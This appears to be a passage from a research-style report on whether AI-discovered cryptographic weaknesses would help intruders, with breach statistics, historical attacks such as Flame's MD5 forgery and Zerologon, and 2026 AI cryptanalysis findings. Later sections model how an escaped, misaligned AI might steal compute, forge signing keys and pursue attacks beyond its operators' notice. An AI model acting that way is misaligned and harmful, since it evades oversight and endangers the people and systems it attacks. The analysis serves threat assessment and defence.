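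Vulnerability catalogues also point away from mathematics. Verizon grouped the exploited vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue by the kind of mistake behind them, and ranked the groups by how many organisations had at least one example:

| Kind of mistake | Share of organisations affected |
|---|---|
| Handling memory unsafely | 89% |
| Controlling access badly | 85% |
| Mismanaging resources, such as using something after releasing it | 80% |
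| Failing to make outside input harmless | 77% |
| Handling files badly | 77% |

Cryptographic mistakes are not among these five. This is not surprising, since Blessing and colleagues found that memory errors outnumbered cryptographic ones even in cryptographic libraries. But cryptographic mistakes could still rank just below the top five and affect many organisations, because the ranking counts organisations rather than vulnerabilities, and one flaw in a widely used program can affect nearly every organisation. When Verizon ranked narrower types of mistake in the same way, each of the top ten affected at least 70% of organisations.

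GCVE's *Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 1,022 vulnerabilities. This is not a count of attacks, because the list includes flaws that nobody has exploited. One entry is a 2024 flaw in Firefox for Android, which stored information about web applications under hashes made with MD5, an old hash function. People can construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash, so one application could overwrite another's information. Cryptographers had known about this weakness for many years, and the programmers could have chosen a better function.

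Mandiant's list of techniques gives the best view of what intruders did to cryptography in actual cases. Its percentages rise in steps of about a quarter of a point, which implies roughly 410 investigations, with 0.2% representing a single case. The technique closest to codebreaking is Kerberoasting, at 1.9%, or about eight cases. An intruder with an ordinary account on a Windows network obtains data encrypted with a key derived from another account's password, then tries likely passwords on its own computer until one decrypts the data. The target can't see the guessing, so this is a real example of the quiet offline attack described earlier. It works only if the password is weak, and it doesn't require a flaw in the encryption algorithm.

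Other intruders got past cryptography by obtaining genuine certificates or tokens. In 8.3% of the investigations, or about 34, they used software signed with a code-signing certificate, which made it look trustworthy. In 5.3% they used access tokens to get into accounts. Forged Kerberos tickets, the tokens of the Windows login system, appear under two headings with one case each. Kutscher adds that ransomware gangs exploited badly configured certificate services to create administrator accounts. The signatures on such certificates are valid because the organisation's own system issued them. In 1.7% of cases, intruders attached an invalid signature to their software, presumably hoping that nobody would check it.

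No technique on Mandiant's list amounts to breaking a sound algorithm, but this sets only a loose upper limit on how often such breaks happen. If a fraction *r* of intrusions involved one, the chance of seeing none in 410 cases would be (1 − *r*)<sup>410</sup>. This falls below 5% only when *r* is above about 0.7%, so even if investigators recognised every break, the list would be compatible with a break in one of every 140 intrusions. Verizon's much larger dataset could give a tighter limit, but its contributors often lack details of what the intruder did.

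### Attempts, attackers and silent decryption

Breach data can't show how well an untried method would work. Suppose attackers make 10,000 phishing attempts and ten succeed, while a single team attempts cryptanalysis and succeeds. Phishing then accounts for ten of the eleven breaches, even though cryptanalysis worked the only time anyone tried it. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk analyst who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, points out that the data leave out failed and blocked attacks. They therefore can't provide the probabilities of success and detection that an intruder would want to compare.

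The shares also reflect what human attackers found convenient. Few criminals can do serious cryptanalysis, so its absence from their break-ins is weak evidence about how an AI that can do it would break in. The data are old by the standards of AI. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and Verizon's cases end in October 2025, more than a year before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings in December 2026. Verizon acknowledged that AI was already changing how attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities in 2026, but its figures do not cover that year. If AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find, the next editions may show even less need for cryptanalysis.

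Some targets are unlike the average victim. An intruder has no reason to attack a company's encryption if the company has two known vulnerabilities open at any given time. An AI developer that keeps its most capable model on a few carefully maintained machines may leave far fewer openings. The statistics show that ordinary methods were enough against thousands of organisations, but those organisations are in the data because they were breached.

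Secret codebreaking would be especially hard to find in these records. Nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's data involve ransomware, whose operators announce themselves because they want money. Victims of quieter attackers often learn late or from someone else. In Mandiant's cases, outsiders such as the police alerted 34% of organisations, and the attackers informed another 14%. Spies went undetected for a median of 122 days. Unlike these intruders, someone who records encrypted traffic as it crosses the internet and decrypts it elsewhere never has to touch the victim's machines, so the victim may have no log to examine and no reason to call an investigator.

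## Real intrusions in which cryptography failed

Shamir's law has well-known exceptions, which show what an attacker gains from defeating cryptography and what else the attack needs. In some, the attackers exploited a broken algorithm or a short key. In others, they relied on a programming error, a guessable secret or a stolen key.

### The wireless network at TJX

TJX is an American retailer that owns the clothing chain Marshalls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *TJX Data Theft Conspirator Sentenced* (2010) describes how Christopher Scott, Albert Gonzalez and others drove along Miami's shopping strips looking for vulnerable wireless networks, then parked nearby or sat in rented rooms until they got in. In July 2005 Scott used the wireless network at Marshalls to reach TJX's servers in Massachusetts, according to the blog garwarner (2008), which published dates from the indictments.

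The stores encrypted their wireless traffic with WEP, a standard that used the RC4 cipher. WEP made each packet's key by joining a short number, which it sent unencrypted, to a fixed secret. In 2001, two years before proposing his law, Adi Shamir showed with Scott Fluhrer and Itsik Mantin that some of those numbers leak information about the secret, so an eavesdropper who records enough packets can work it out.

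The official accounts do not state outright that Scott cracked WEP. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention* (2007) concludes only that the intruder "may have" reached customer data because of weak encryption. In June 2003, the body that developed WEP recommended replacing it, but TJX did not start until October 2005, three months after the break-in.

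The US consumer-protection agency, the FTC (2008), alleged that TJX allowed weak passwords, had no firewall around the computers that authorised card payments, and did too little to detect intruders. TJX sent card data to the issuers unencrypted for approval, so once inside, the thieves could record it in transit. TJX believed they also had the decryption tool for its stored data.

The intrusion affected an estimated 45 million cards. TJX discovered it in December 2006, seventeen months after it began. Scott received seven years in prison and Gonzalez twenty (U.S. Department of Justice, *Leader of Hacking Ring Sentenced for Massive Identity Thefts*, 2010).

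### Flame and the forged Microsoft update

Flame was a spying program that recorded keystrokes, screens, nearby conversations and network traffic. The Russian security company Kaspersky found it in May 2012 while searching for another program that was deleting data across the Middle East. Windows 7 machines were accepting Flame as a genuine update from Microsoft. Kaspersky's *The Flame* notes that it was infecting fully patched machines, which had suggested a zero-day, a flaw not yet known to Microsoft.

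By forging Microsoft's signature, Flame's developers turned the system that repairs vulnerabilities into a way of delivering malware, and users saw no warning.

The forgery was possible because of a mistake at Microsoft. Businesses that let staff use a Windows server remotely could automatically obtain a certificate from Microsoft that was meant only for licensing, but Windows also trusted it for signing software. On versions before Vista, any of these businesses could have signed a program as Microsoft without cryptanalysis. Later versions rejected the certificates because they contained a field, marked critical, that Windows could not interpret. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) says the attackers had to remove that field while keeping the signature valid.

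They did this by attacking MD5, the hash function Microsoft used for these certificates. Microsoft signed a certificate's hash, so its signature would also be valid for any other certificate with the same hash. Two inputs with the same hash are called a collision. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced the first real MD5 collisions in 2004, but the inputs could differ only in some random-looking data. In 2007 Marc Stevens and colleagues found a more useful method, the chosen-prefix collision, in which an attacker writes two different beginnings and computes a short block of data to add to each so that the hashes match.

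Flame's developers prepared a harmless licensing certificate and a malicious one for signing software. They got Microsoft to sign the harmless certificate, then copied the signature to the malicious one. They hid the malicious certificate's computed data and unwanted field inside an obsolete field that Windows ignored.

To compute the collision, the attackers had to predict the innocent certificate exactly, including a serial number that depended on how many milliseconds Microsoft's server had been running. Sotirov's *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* (2012) estimates that they had to request the certificate within a one-millisecond window, so most attempts would have failed. He thought the forgery therefore probably cost 10 to 100 times as much as a similar one that he, Stevens and others had demonstrated in 2008.

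Fillinger and Stevens (2015), in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, reconstructed the calculation from the one surviving certificate. Their closest match needed about 2<sup>49.3</sup> basic MD5 operations for each collision. That is about 40,000 hours on a single processor core, or three days on 560 cores. A general search that did not exploit MD5's weaknesses would have needed 2<sup>64.85</sup> operations, which is

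2<sup>64.85 − 49.3</sup> = 2<sup>15.55</sup> ≈ 48,000

times as many. Cryptanalysis therefore reduced more than 200,000 years of work on one core to something a university could afford.

In 2012 Stevens said the design of Flame's cryptographic attack had required "world-class cryptanalysis", according to his employer, the Dutch research institute CWI. Three years later he and Fillinger still thought it took significant expertise, but they found no superior techniques in it, and several parts were worse than published methods. Stevens and his colleagues had released their own tools in June 2009, eight months before the forgery. Flame's developers used a different method, perhaps because they had already started work on it.

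The forged signature helped Flame spread within a network but did not get it into one. Kaspersky's *‘Gadget’ in the middle* explains that an infected machine intercepted update requests from other machines on the same local network and sent those machines the fake update. Kaspersky did not know how Flame infected the first machine, but suspected targeted attacks and could not rule out a zero-day. Flame could also spread through a vulnerability in Windows' printing software or by using an administrator's rights. The cryptanalysis added a dependable way to move between fully patched machines.

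Flame's developers were probably working for the US and Israel. AFP's *US, Israel made Flame virus to thwart Iran* (2012) repeats a Washington Post report that the NSA, the CIA and Israel's military built Flame to gather intelligence on Iran. The Post relied on unnamed Western officials, and neither government had confirmed this. Kaspersky inferred from Flame's targets and complexity that a state was responsible, and later found that it shared some code with Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment.

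Kaspersky's *New investigation points to three new Flame-related malicious programs* reports that more than 5,000 infected machines sent over five gigabytes of data a week to a single server. The BBC's *Flame* says that most of the targets were in Iran and that the operators were especially interested in technical drawings.

Flame's forged certificate dated from February 2010, and Microsoft blocked it in June 2012, within a week of Flame's public exposure. Microsoft could act this fast because it only had to stop trusting one group of certificates, not replace an algorithm everywhere. It had barred certificate authorities from using MD5 signatures since January 2009, and could have prevented the attack if it had not overlooked its own licensing service.

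### Certificates with short keys

An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can compute the private key. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999. By 2011 a small group of computers could do it in a couple of weeks.

*RSA-512 Certificates abused in the wild* (2011), by the Dutch security company Fox-IT, describes an attacker who signed malware with nine certificates belonging to websites, including those of British colleges and a Taiwanese company. The certificates had no stated purpose, so Windows could accept them for signing software. The attacker, whom Fox-IT did not name, targeted governments, political organisations and the defence industry.

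Fox-IT inferred the factoring, which nobody observed, from the length of the keys. All nine had 512 bits, and a thief stealing keys from websites would probably have picked up longer ones too. A public database showed which sites used 512-bit keys. This is fairly strong circumstantial evidence, and people familiar with the Malaysian part of the investigation also thought the key there had probably not been stolen.

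Even with valid signatures, the attacker had to get the malware onto victims' computers. Some of it came in PDF documents that exploited a vulnerability. Browser makers and Microsoft eventually stopped trusting the Malaysian company that had issued several of the certificates. Microsoft's *Fraudulent Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2011) says the company had issued 22 certificates with 512-bit keys.

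Factoring the key took few resources and was hard to detect, because the attacker could work from the public key without accessing the owner's server. Other attackers got certificates without attacking the cryptography. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued rogue certificates. Fox-IT found traces pointing to someone in Iran. CERT-EU (2019) warned that malware authors were increasingly obtaining genuine certificates from authorities that sometimes failed to check who was applying.

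### Sound algorithms used badly

In 2020 Tom Tervoort, a researcher at the Dutch company Secura, found that Microsoft had misused a sound cipher, AES. Computers on a Windows network used it to prove their identity to the domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts. AES was running in a mode that needs a fresh random starting value each time, but Microsoft's design always used the same one.

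*Zerologon* (Tervoort, 2020) showed that this flaw made a trivial answer correct for one key in 256. The server created a new key for each attempt and set no limit on attempts. The chance that an intruder fails *n* times in a row is (255/256)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 2% for 1,000 tries. An intruder needs 256 tries on average, which takes about three seconds. If all 64 bits of the answer had been unpredictable, guessing at the same speed would have taken about seven billion years.

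An intruder could use Zerologon without credentials, but needed a foothold from which to contact the domain controller. *Ryuk in 5 Hours* (The DFIR Report, 2020) describes a ransomware gang that got in with a phishing email, used Zerologon less than two hours later, and had ransomware across the network within five hours of the email.

State hackers also used Zerologon. CISA's *APT Actors Chaining Vulnerabilities Against SLTT, Critical Infrastructure, and Elections Organizations* describes intruders who entered American government networks through vulnerabilities in remote-access software and then used Zerologon. They reached some systems that support elections, but CISA had no evidence that they had altered election data. An update by CISA and the FBI named a Russian state-sponsored group, Berserk Bear. Microsoft had separately reported an Iranian state group exploiting the flaw, according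 to Threatpost's *Election Systems Under Attack via Microsoft Zerologon Exploits*. Microsoft had released a fix in August 2020, before Tervoort published the details, so these attackers relied on organisations that had not installed it.

Thefts from cryptocurrency wallets show how much an attacker can gain when a sound algorithm is used with a predictable key. A wallet's private key should be a random number of about 256 bits. Some wallet software started its random-number generator from a 32-bit value, so it could produce only 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) keys. A thief can generate them all on an ordinary computer and look for matching addresses in the public ledger.

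In July 2023 thieves emptied wallets created with one such program, Libbitcoin Explorer, and took about $900,000. In a much larger theft in December 2020, someone moved about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.5 billion, from wallets linked to LuBian, a Chinese mining business. Researchers later traced the wallets' keys to a similar 32-bit weakness. The thief's identity is still disputed. In October 2025 American prosecutors announced that the US government held about the same number of bitcoin, which they linked to an alleged fraud, but they did not explain how it had obtained them. A Chinese government agency accused the US of the original theft.

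These thieves needed no foothold. The ledger is public, and the network accepts a correctly signed payment from anyone.

### A stolen key and an old cipher

In May 2023 hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email with tokens they had signed themselves. They had somehow obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 that the company should already have retired, so they could create valid signatures without breaking the cryptography. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a faulty check made Microsoft's servers accept it for organisations' email as well.

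Microsoft and the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board attributed the intrusion to hackers based in China, and the board linked them to the Chinese state. The hackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail in June, and Microsoft then blocked the key. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft first suggested that the key had leaked in a record of a computer crash, but later said it had found no such record containing the key.

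The Storm-0558 hackers bypassed the cryptography, but they could have forged the same tokens by computing the private key from the public one. The intrusion is therefore good evidence of how damaging a practical break of a major signature scheme could be. AI agents also stole signing keys in 2026.

The 2024 attack on Ascension, an American hospital group, exploited both old cryptography and weak passwords. According to US senator Ron Wyden, whose staff spoke to the company, a contractor clicked a malicious link in search results, which gave the hackers a foothold. They then used Kerberoasting, the offline password guessing described earlier, to gain administrator rights. Microsoft's login system still allowed the old RC4 cipher, which made the guessing easier.

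RC4 made passwords faster to guess here, but its known mathematical flaws did not matter. When Windows uses RC4 for these logins, it turns the password into a key with one quick calculation. With AES, it repeats a slower calculation thousands of times. If each guess takes a thousand times as long, a search that would have lasted 17 minutes takes about 12 days.

The attackers' ransomware forced hospital staff to work on paper for weeks, and the breach affected about 5.6 million people. CNN's sources blamed Black Basta, a ransomware gang, but this is not an official attribution. Ascension restored its electronic records in June 2024. Microsoft later announced that it would turn off RC4 by default in this part of Windows by mid-2026.

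### Did cryptanalysis ever work alone?

| Case | Weakness public since | Attackers used it | What else they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TJX | 2001 | 2005 (probably) | To be within radio range, and poor security inside |
| Flame | 2004 | 2010 | An infected machine on the same network |
| 512-bit certificates | 1999 | By 2010 | A way to deliver the malware |
| Zerologon | August 2020 | Autumn 2020 | A foothold |
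| LuBian wallets | Not yet public | 2020 | Nothing |
| Storm-0558 | No weak algorithm | 2023 | The stolen key and a faulty check |
| Ascension | 2014 | 2024 | A foothold and a weak password |

TJX is the only case here in which breaking an algorithm was probably enough by itself to give the attackers initial access. The thieves could record encrypted traffic from a car park and recover a key that would let them into the network. The wallet thieves also needed only computation, but they exploited bad random numbers. Strangers could reach both systems, TJX's by radio and the wallets over the internet.

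Cryptographers had published the problems with WEP, MD5 and 512-bit keys years before these attacks, and the system owners could have replaced all three. Flame used a new variant of a known attack. These cases therefore provide little evidence about an AI that finds a weakness nobody else knows, since following published advice would not protect anyone against it.

It does suggest that attackers use cryptanalysis when it takes few resources. The person who factored nine keys and the developers of Flame could have looked for keys to steal, but chose cryptanalysis instead. That fits the idea that Shamir's law holds only while cryptanalysis is scarce.

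### What the Snowden documents showed

Intelligence agencies hide their successes, and Flame went undetected for at least two years, so there may well be other cryptanalytic attacks that nobody has found.

The best evidence about what stays secret comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. They described a programme called Bullrun, through which the NSA could read large amounts of encrypted internet traffic. Its methods included stealing keys, hacking computers to get data before it was encrypted, persuading companies to weaken their products and influencing public standards. The project aimed at companies' products cost about $250 million a year. The NSA also used supercomputers for codebreaking, and the 2013 intelligence budget described investment in groundbreaking cryptanalysis.

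Snowden said that strong encryption worked if people implemented it properly, but that the NSA could often get around it because the computers at either end were so poorly secured. Documents from 2012, which Der Spiegel published in 2014, partly support him. In them, NSA analysts reported that they could not decrypt some messages protected by PGP, a widely available email encryption program. But the documents are old and incomplete, and Snowden may not have had access to files on the NSA's most closely guarded successes.

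One substantial attack on cryptography probably succeeded. It targeted a common method by which two computers agree on a secret key. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues found that many computers using this method relied on the same 1,024-bit prime number, so most of the work of breaking one connection could be reused on the others. They estimated that a machine costing a few hundred million dollars could do that work for one prime in a year. Breaking the most common prime would have let an eavesdropper read connections to about two-thirds of the servers for one major type of virtual private network, which organisations use to protect remote access.

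Adrian and colleagues argued that this would fit the Snowden documents' account of how the NSA decrypted such traffic, but they could not prove that the NSA had done it. The attack would have been real cryptanalysis on an enormous scale, although the NSA would still have needed access to the cables or equipment carrying the traffic.

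## What AI has found in the mathematics of cryptography

Most attackers who broke algorithms in the past relied on weaknesses that cryptographers had published years earlier. In 2026 AI models found weaknesses that nobody had published, including some in cryptography that protects the internet today. Coding agents also helped people set records in factoring, the problem RSA's security depends on. Some of these results would help an intruder much more than others.

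### Why 896 bits is not 2,048

Factoring an RSA key means finding the two primes that its owner multiplied to make it. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes searching, which becomes hopeless for very large numbers. Mathematicians have worked on factoring for about 350 years, according to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026).

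One shortcut for factoring a number is to find two squares that differ by that number. For example, 3,233 = 3,249 − 16 = 57² − 4². A difference of two squares always splits into factors, so 3,233 = (57 − 4) × (57 + 4) = 53 × 61. The best published method for large numbers, the number field sieve, builds on this idea. Many machines separately collect pieces of a solution, and a final computation combines them into two suitable squares.

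For a number *N*, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln *N*)<sup>2/3</sup>).

An extra bit doubles the work of blind guessing but adds only a few percent to the work of factoring, so RSA keys have to be very long. Over hundreds of bits the increase is still enormous:

| Length of the number | Decimal digits | Work compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 250 | 0.15 |
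| 862 bits | 260 | 0.4 |
| 896 bits | 270 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 309 | 30 |
| 2,048 bits | 617 | 35 billion |

If a group of machines took a month for 896 bits, it would take two and a half years for 1,024 bits and about three billion years for 2,048 bits. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out memory and other practical limits.

The public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which a company once published to test the state of the art, had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The agents adapted open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

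This was engineering rather than new mathematics, and it leaves 2,048-bit keys about as safe as before. But Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which is plausible if that takes only about thirty times the work he had just done.

### Old keys and unexplained numbers

In November Google DeepMind announced two further weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, which its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring 1,024-bit keys in bulk, which would suit an attacker with many targets. Standards bodies stopped recommending keys of this size more than a decade ago, so owners who never updated their equipment are most at risk.

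A month earlier, Claude had solved a puzzle about elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the points on a curve and a rule for adding one point to another. The private key is a large number *k*, and the public key is the point you get by adding a standard starting point to itself *k* times. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody has published a quick way to recover *k* from the public key. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best published attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. RSA needs a 3,072-bit key to match that, so elliptic curves have become very popular.

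Widely used US elliptic curves were generated from fixed numbers called seeds, which the NSA supplied without explanation for a 2000 standard. Some people suspected that the agency had tried seed after seed until it found a curve with a secret weakness. People looking for the seeds' origin had been following an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal Claude model took under half an hour to work out that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

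A deliberate backdoor is now much less plausible. But the seeds provide little evidence about how strong the curves are, because a weakness shared by all curves of that size would exist whichever seed the NSA had used.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Someone who knows the grid only through a few long, slanting steps will find it very hard to work out the shortest step between two points, and the standards rely on problems of this kind. To keep keys small, they use structured lattices, in which a short pattern determines the whole grid.

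The pattern helps an attacker who has a big enough quantum computer. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) explain in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that the algorithms gain less strength than cryptographers expected as keys grow impractically large. This makes no difference at the key sizes people use. Bellovin writes that the attack would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

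Anthropic showed the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it. The company said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, agreed that the work would not threaten today's encryption, according to Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*.

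Security experts drew different conclusions about the new standards. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, worried that they could be easier for AI to attack because cryptographers have studied them for less time than RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, found the papers somewhat reassuring, since AI companies were evidently attacking the new standards and these results were the best they had found. Valsorda's argument is reasonable evidence about the models of late 2026 but weaker evidence about the next ones.

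### The announcements of 2 to 5 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, the networks that handle US classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these discoveries, together with quantum computers, were a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

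The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA, in its technical guidance, listed algorithms to find and remove but did not say anyone had broken or weakened them. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call to move faster.

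Some early coverage linked the warning to the lattice papers, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), which presented the NSA's push as a response to them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, then told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned other algorithms now in use. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but said it posed no immediate threat.

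On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods, give exact dates of discovery or estimate the resources an attack would need. They also did not say whether they had found the same weakness, or how much their researchers had helped the models.

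Even so, AI can now do new cryptanalysis. Whitehouse works for neither company, and two separate discoveries are unlikely to be luck. If two companies' models could do this within months, other developers' models may soon do it too.

### Which algorithms are affected?

Outsiders have had only hints to work from, and Valsorda's reading of the NSA's guidance has been the most influential. The agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. That includes P-256, a 256-bit curve that much of the internet uses. The list also includes signatures based on Curve25519, another 256-bit curve, and a family of methods that mostly use curves of about that size. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be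 a significant threat without big progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such progress.

*Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi was less convinced. The NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier, so the curve's absence from the new guidance is weak evidence of a new break. But Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 "was broken". Google also plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Google may just be cautious, and Schneier didn't know the details. Still, the hints together make it likely that AI has weakened 256-bit curves.

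The evidence about RSA seems to conflict. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, said the company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". In posts collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he also advised people on what to assume about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". But the Financial Times reported that the AI findings did not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

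Both could be right. Prince was urging people to replace old systems, and RSA and elliptic curves need replacing because quantum computers could break them. His advice makes sense even without a new attack on RSA. The NSA's guidance accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, and even 2,048-bit keys for some older equipment. Bellovin takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. It would be odd for the NSA to recommend RSA for classified networks if it knew of a practical attack, although it may not know of every attack.

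| Algorithm | Signs of a new weakness | Signs that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves | The NSA's list, Schneier's source, Chrome's plan | Kobeissi's doubt about the list |
| RSA, 2,048 bits or more | Prince's advice | The Financial Times report, the NSA's stopgap advice |
| P-384 | Prince's advice, which covers all elliptic curves | The NSA's stopgap advice |
| Post-quantum standards | The lattice papers, at impractical sizes | Statements by NIST and by Anthropic and OpenAI |

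NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its own standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST seems to mean the lattice papers and not the undisclosed findings. Assurance about the undisclosed findings comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which do have a stake in its being true, since they are moving their own systems to the new standards.

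The NSA's warning and the milder joint statement are also compatible. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, so it has to worry about recorded messages that nobody can decrypt today. Valsorda suggests another possibility, that the attack already works for a few very wealthy organisations, which would make the threat immediate but not widespread.

### Keeping the attack secret

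*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) argues that the NSA's decision to drop P-256 in 2015 would make sense if the agency could already attack 256-bit curves at great expense. This is speculation, and the NSA publicly attributed the change to the threat of quantum computers. If Wang were right, the agency would have been decrypting selected traffic for a decade without leaving evidence for breach investigators to count.

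The NSA is now trying to limit who else can find such attacks. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request. Anthropic's pause began in October. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work in the field, a rule that it sees important findings first, and limits on what commercial users can ask models to do.

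Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research instead, because nobody can have a monopoly on mathematics. Schneier expects OpenAI's pause to help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that defenders benefit when researchers find weaknesses early.

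The measures most relevant to a misaligned AI are those inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their internal models from helping to develop new attacks. But a model that found a weakness once could presumably find it again without access to the earlier findings. Training a model to refuse people's requests wouldn't necessarily stop it from pursuing the mathematics for its own purposes, and operators would have to notice that it was doing so.

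### What a weakness would be worth to an intruder

How much such an AI would gain depends first on the cost of the attack. When cryptographers call an algorithm broken, they mean that it is weaker than it should be, which can still leave it far out of reach. Suppose that a graphics chip can take five billion steps a second in an attack on an elliptic curve and costs $2 an hour to rent:

| Steps to find one private key | Time on one chip | Cost |
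|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>128</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> years | $4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2<sup>80</sup> | 7.7 million years | $130 billion |
| 2<sup>72</sup> | 30,000 years | $520 million |
| 2<sup>64</sup> | 117 years | $2 million |

A cryptographer would call a 256-bit curve broken in each of the last three rows. A criminal gang could carry out only the attack in the last row, and a state could perhaps also carry out the one in the third row. int08h jokes that AI has reduced 2<sup>128</sup> to 2<sup>64</sup>, but nobody has published evidence for any particular figure.

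An AI that escaped its operators would have to pay for the chips or steal time on them. Stealing that much time would first require many ordinary break-ins, which someone might notice. If breaking a key costs $2 million, an AI would usually do better to look for a stolen password, but it might spend that much to break an especially valuable signing key.

The effort needed to break a key may also depend on what the attack requires besides the public key, a question int08h raises. If it needs many signatures from the same key, a website's key would be a much easier target than a software maker's, because a web server may produce a signature every time someone connects, while a company might sign software only once a week. If the attack relies on a huge table computed once, breaking the first key would take a great deal of computation and breaking later ones would take little, as in the attack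 that Adrian and colleagues described in 2015. Millions of users share the same standard curves, so such a table would be useful against all of them.

An attack's usefulness also depends on what it breaks. If it defeats the exchange of secret keys at the start of a connection, the intruder can read recorded traffic. But modern systems create new keys for each connection, so an attack that needs a lot of computation would reveal one conversation at a time, and the intruder would gain a foothold only if that conversation contained something like a password.

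A signing key is more useful to an intruder, because its owner may keep it for years and computing it once would let the intruder forge any number of signatures. An AI that computed a key like the one the Storm-0558 hackers stole could log in from anywhere without first breaking into the owner's network. This is the clearest way the new findings could give an AI a foothold.

Other forgeries work only if the intruder is in the right place on the network. To use a fake website certificate, an intruder has to get between a visitor and the real website. Flame similarly needed an infected computer on the victim's network to deliver its fake update. An intruder who can't forge a certificate for one website directly might attack a certificate authority's key instead, since browsers accept certificates from many authorities. Valsorda warns that authentication is secure only after a system stops trusting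 every vulnerable key, so a company gains little by replacing its own key if its computers still trust another vulnerable one.

Valsorda wants engineers to prioritize the move to post-quantum cryptography over all their other cryptographic work. But he says vulnerabilities that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer "might still matter more than cryptography".

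## Intrusions that people carried out with AI

Spies and criminals were using AI to break into computer systems well before the cryptographic findings of December 2026. In the campaigns with detailed public accounts, they got in through software flaws, weak or stolen credentials, and deception.

### Espionage with Claude Code

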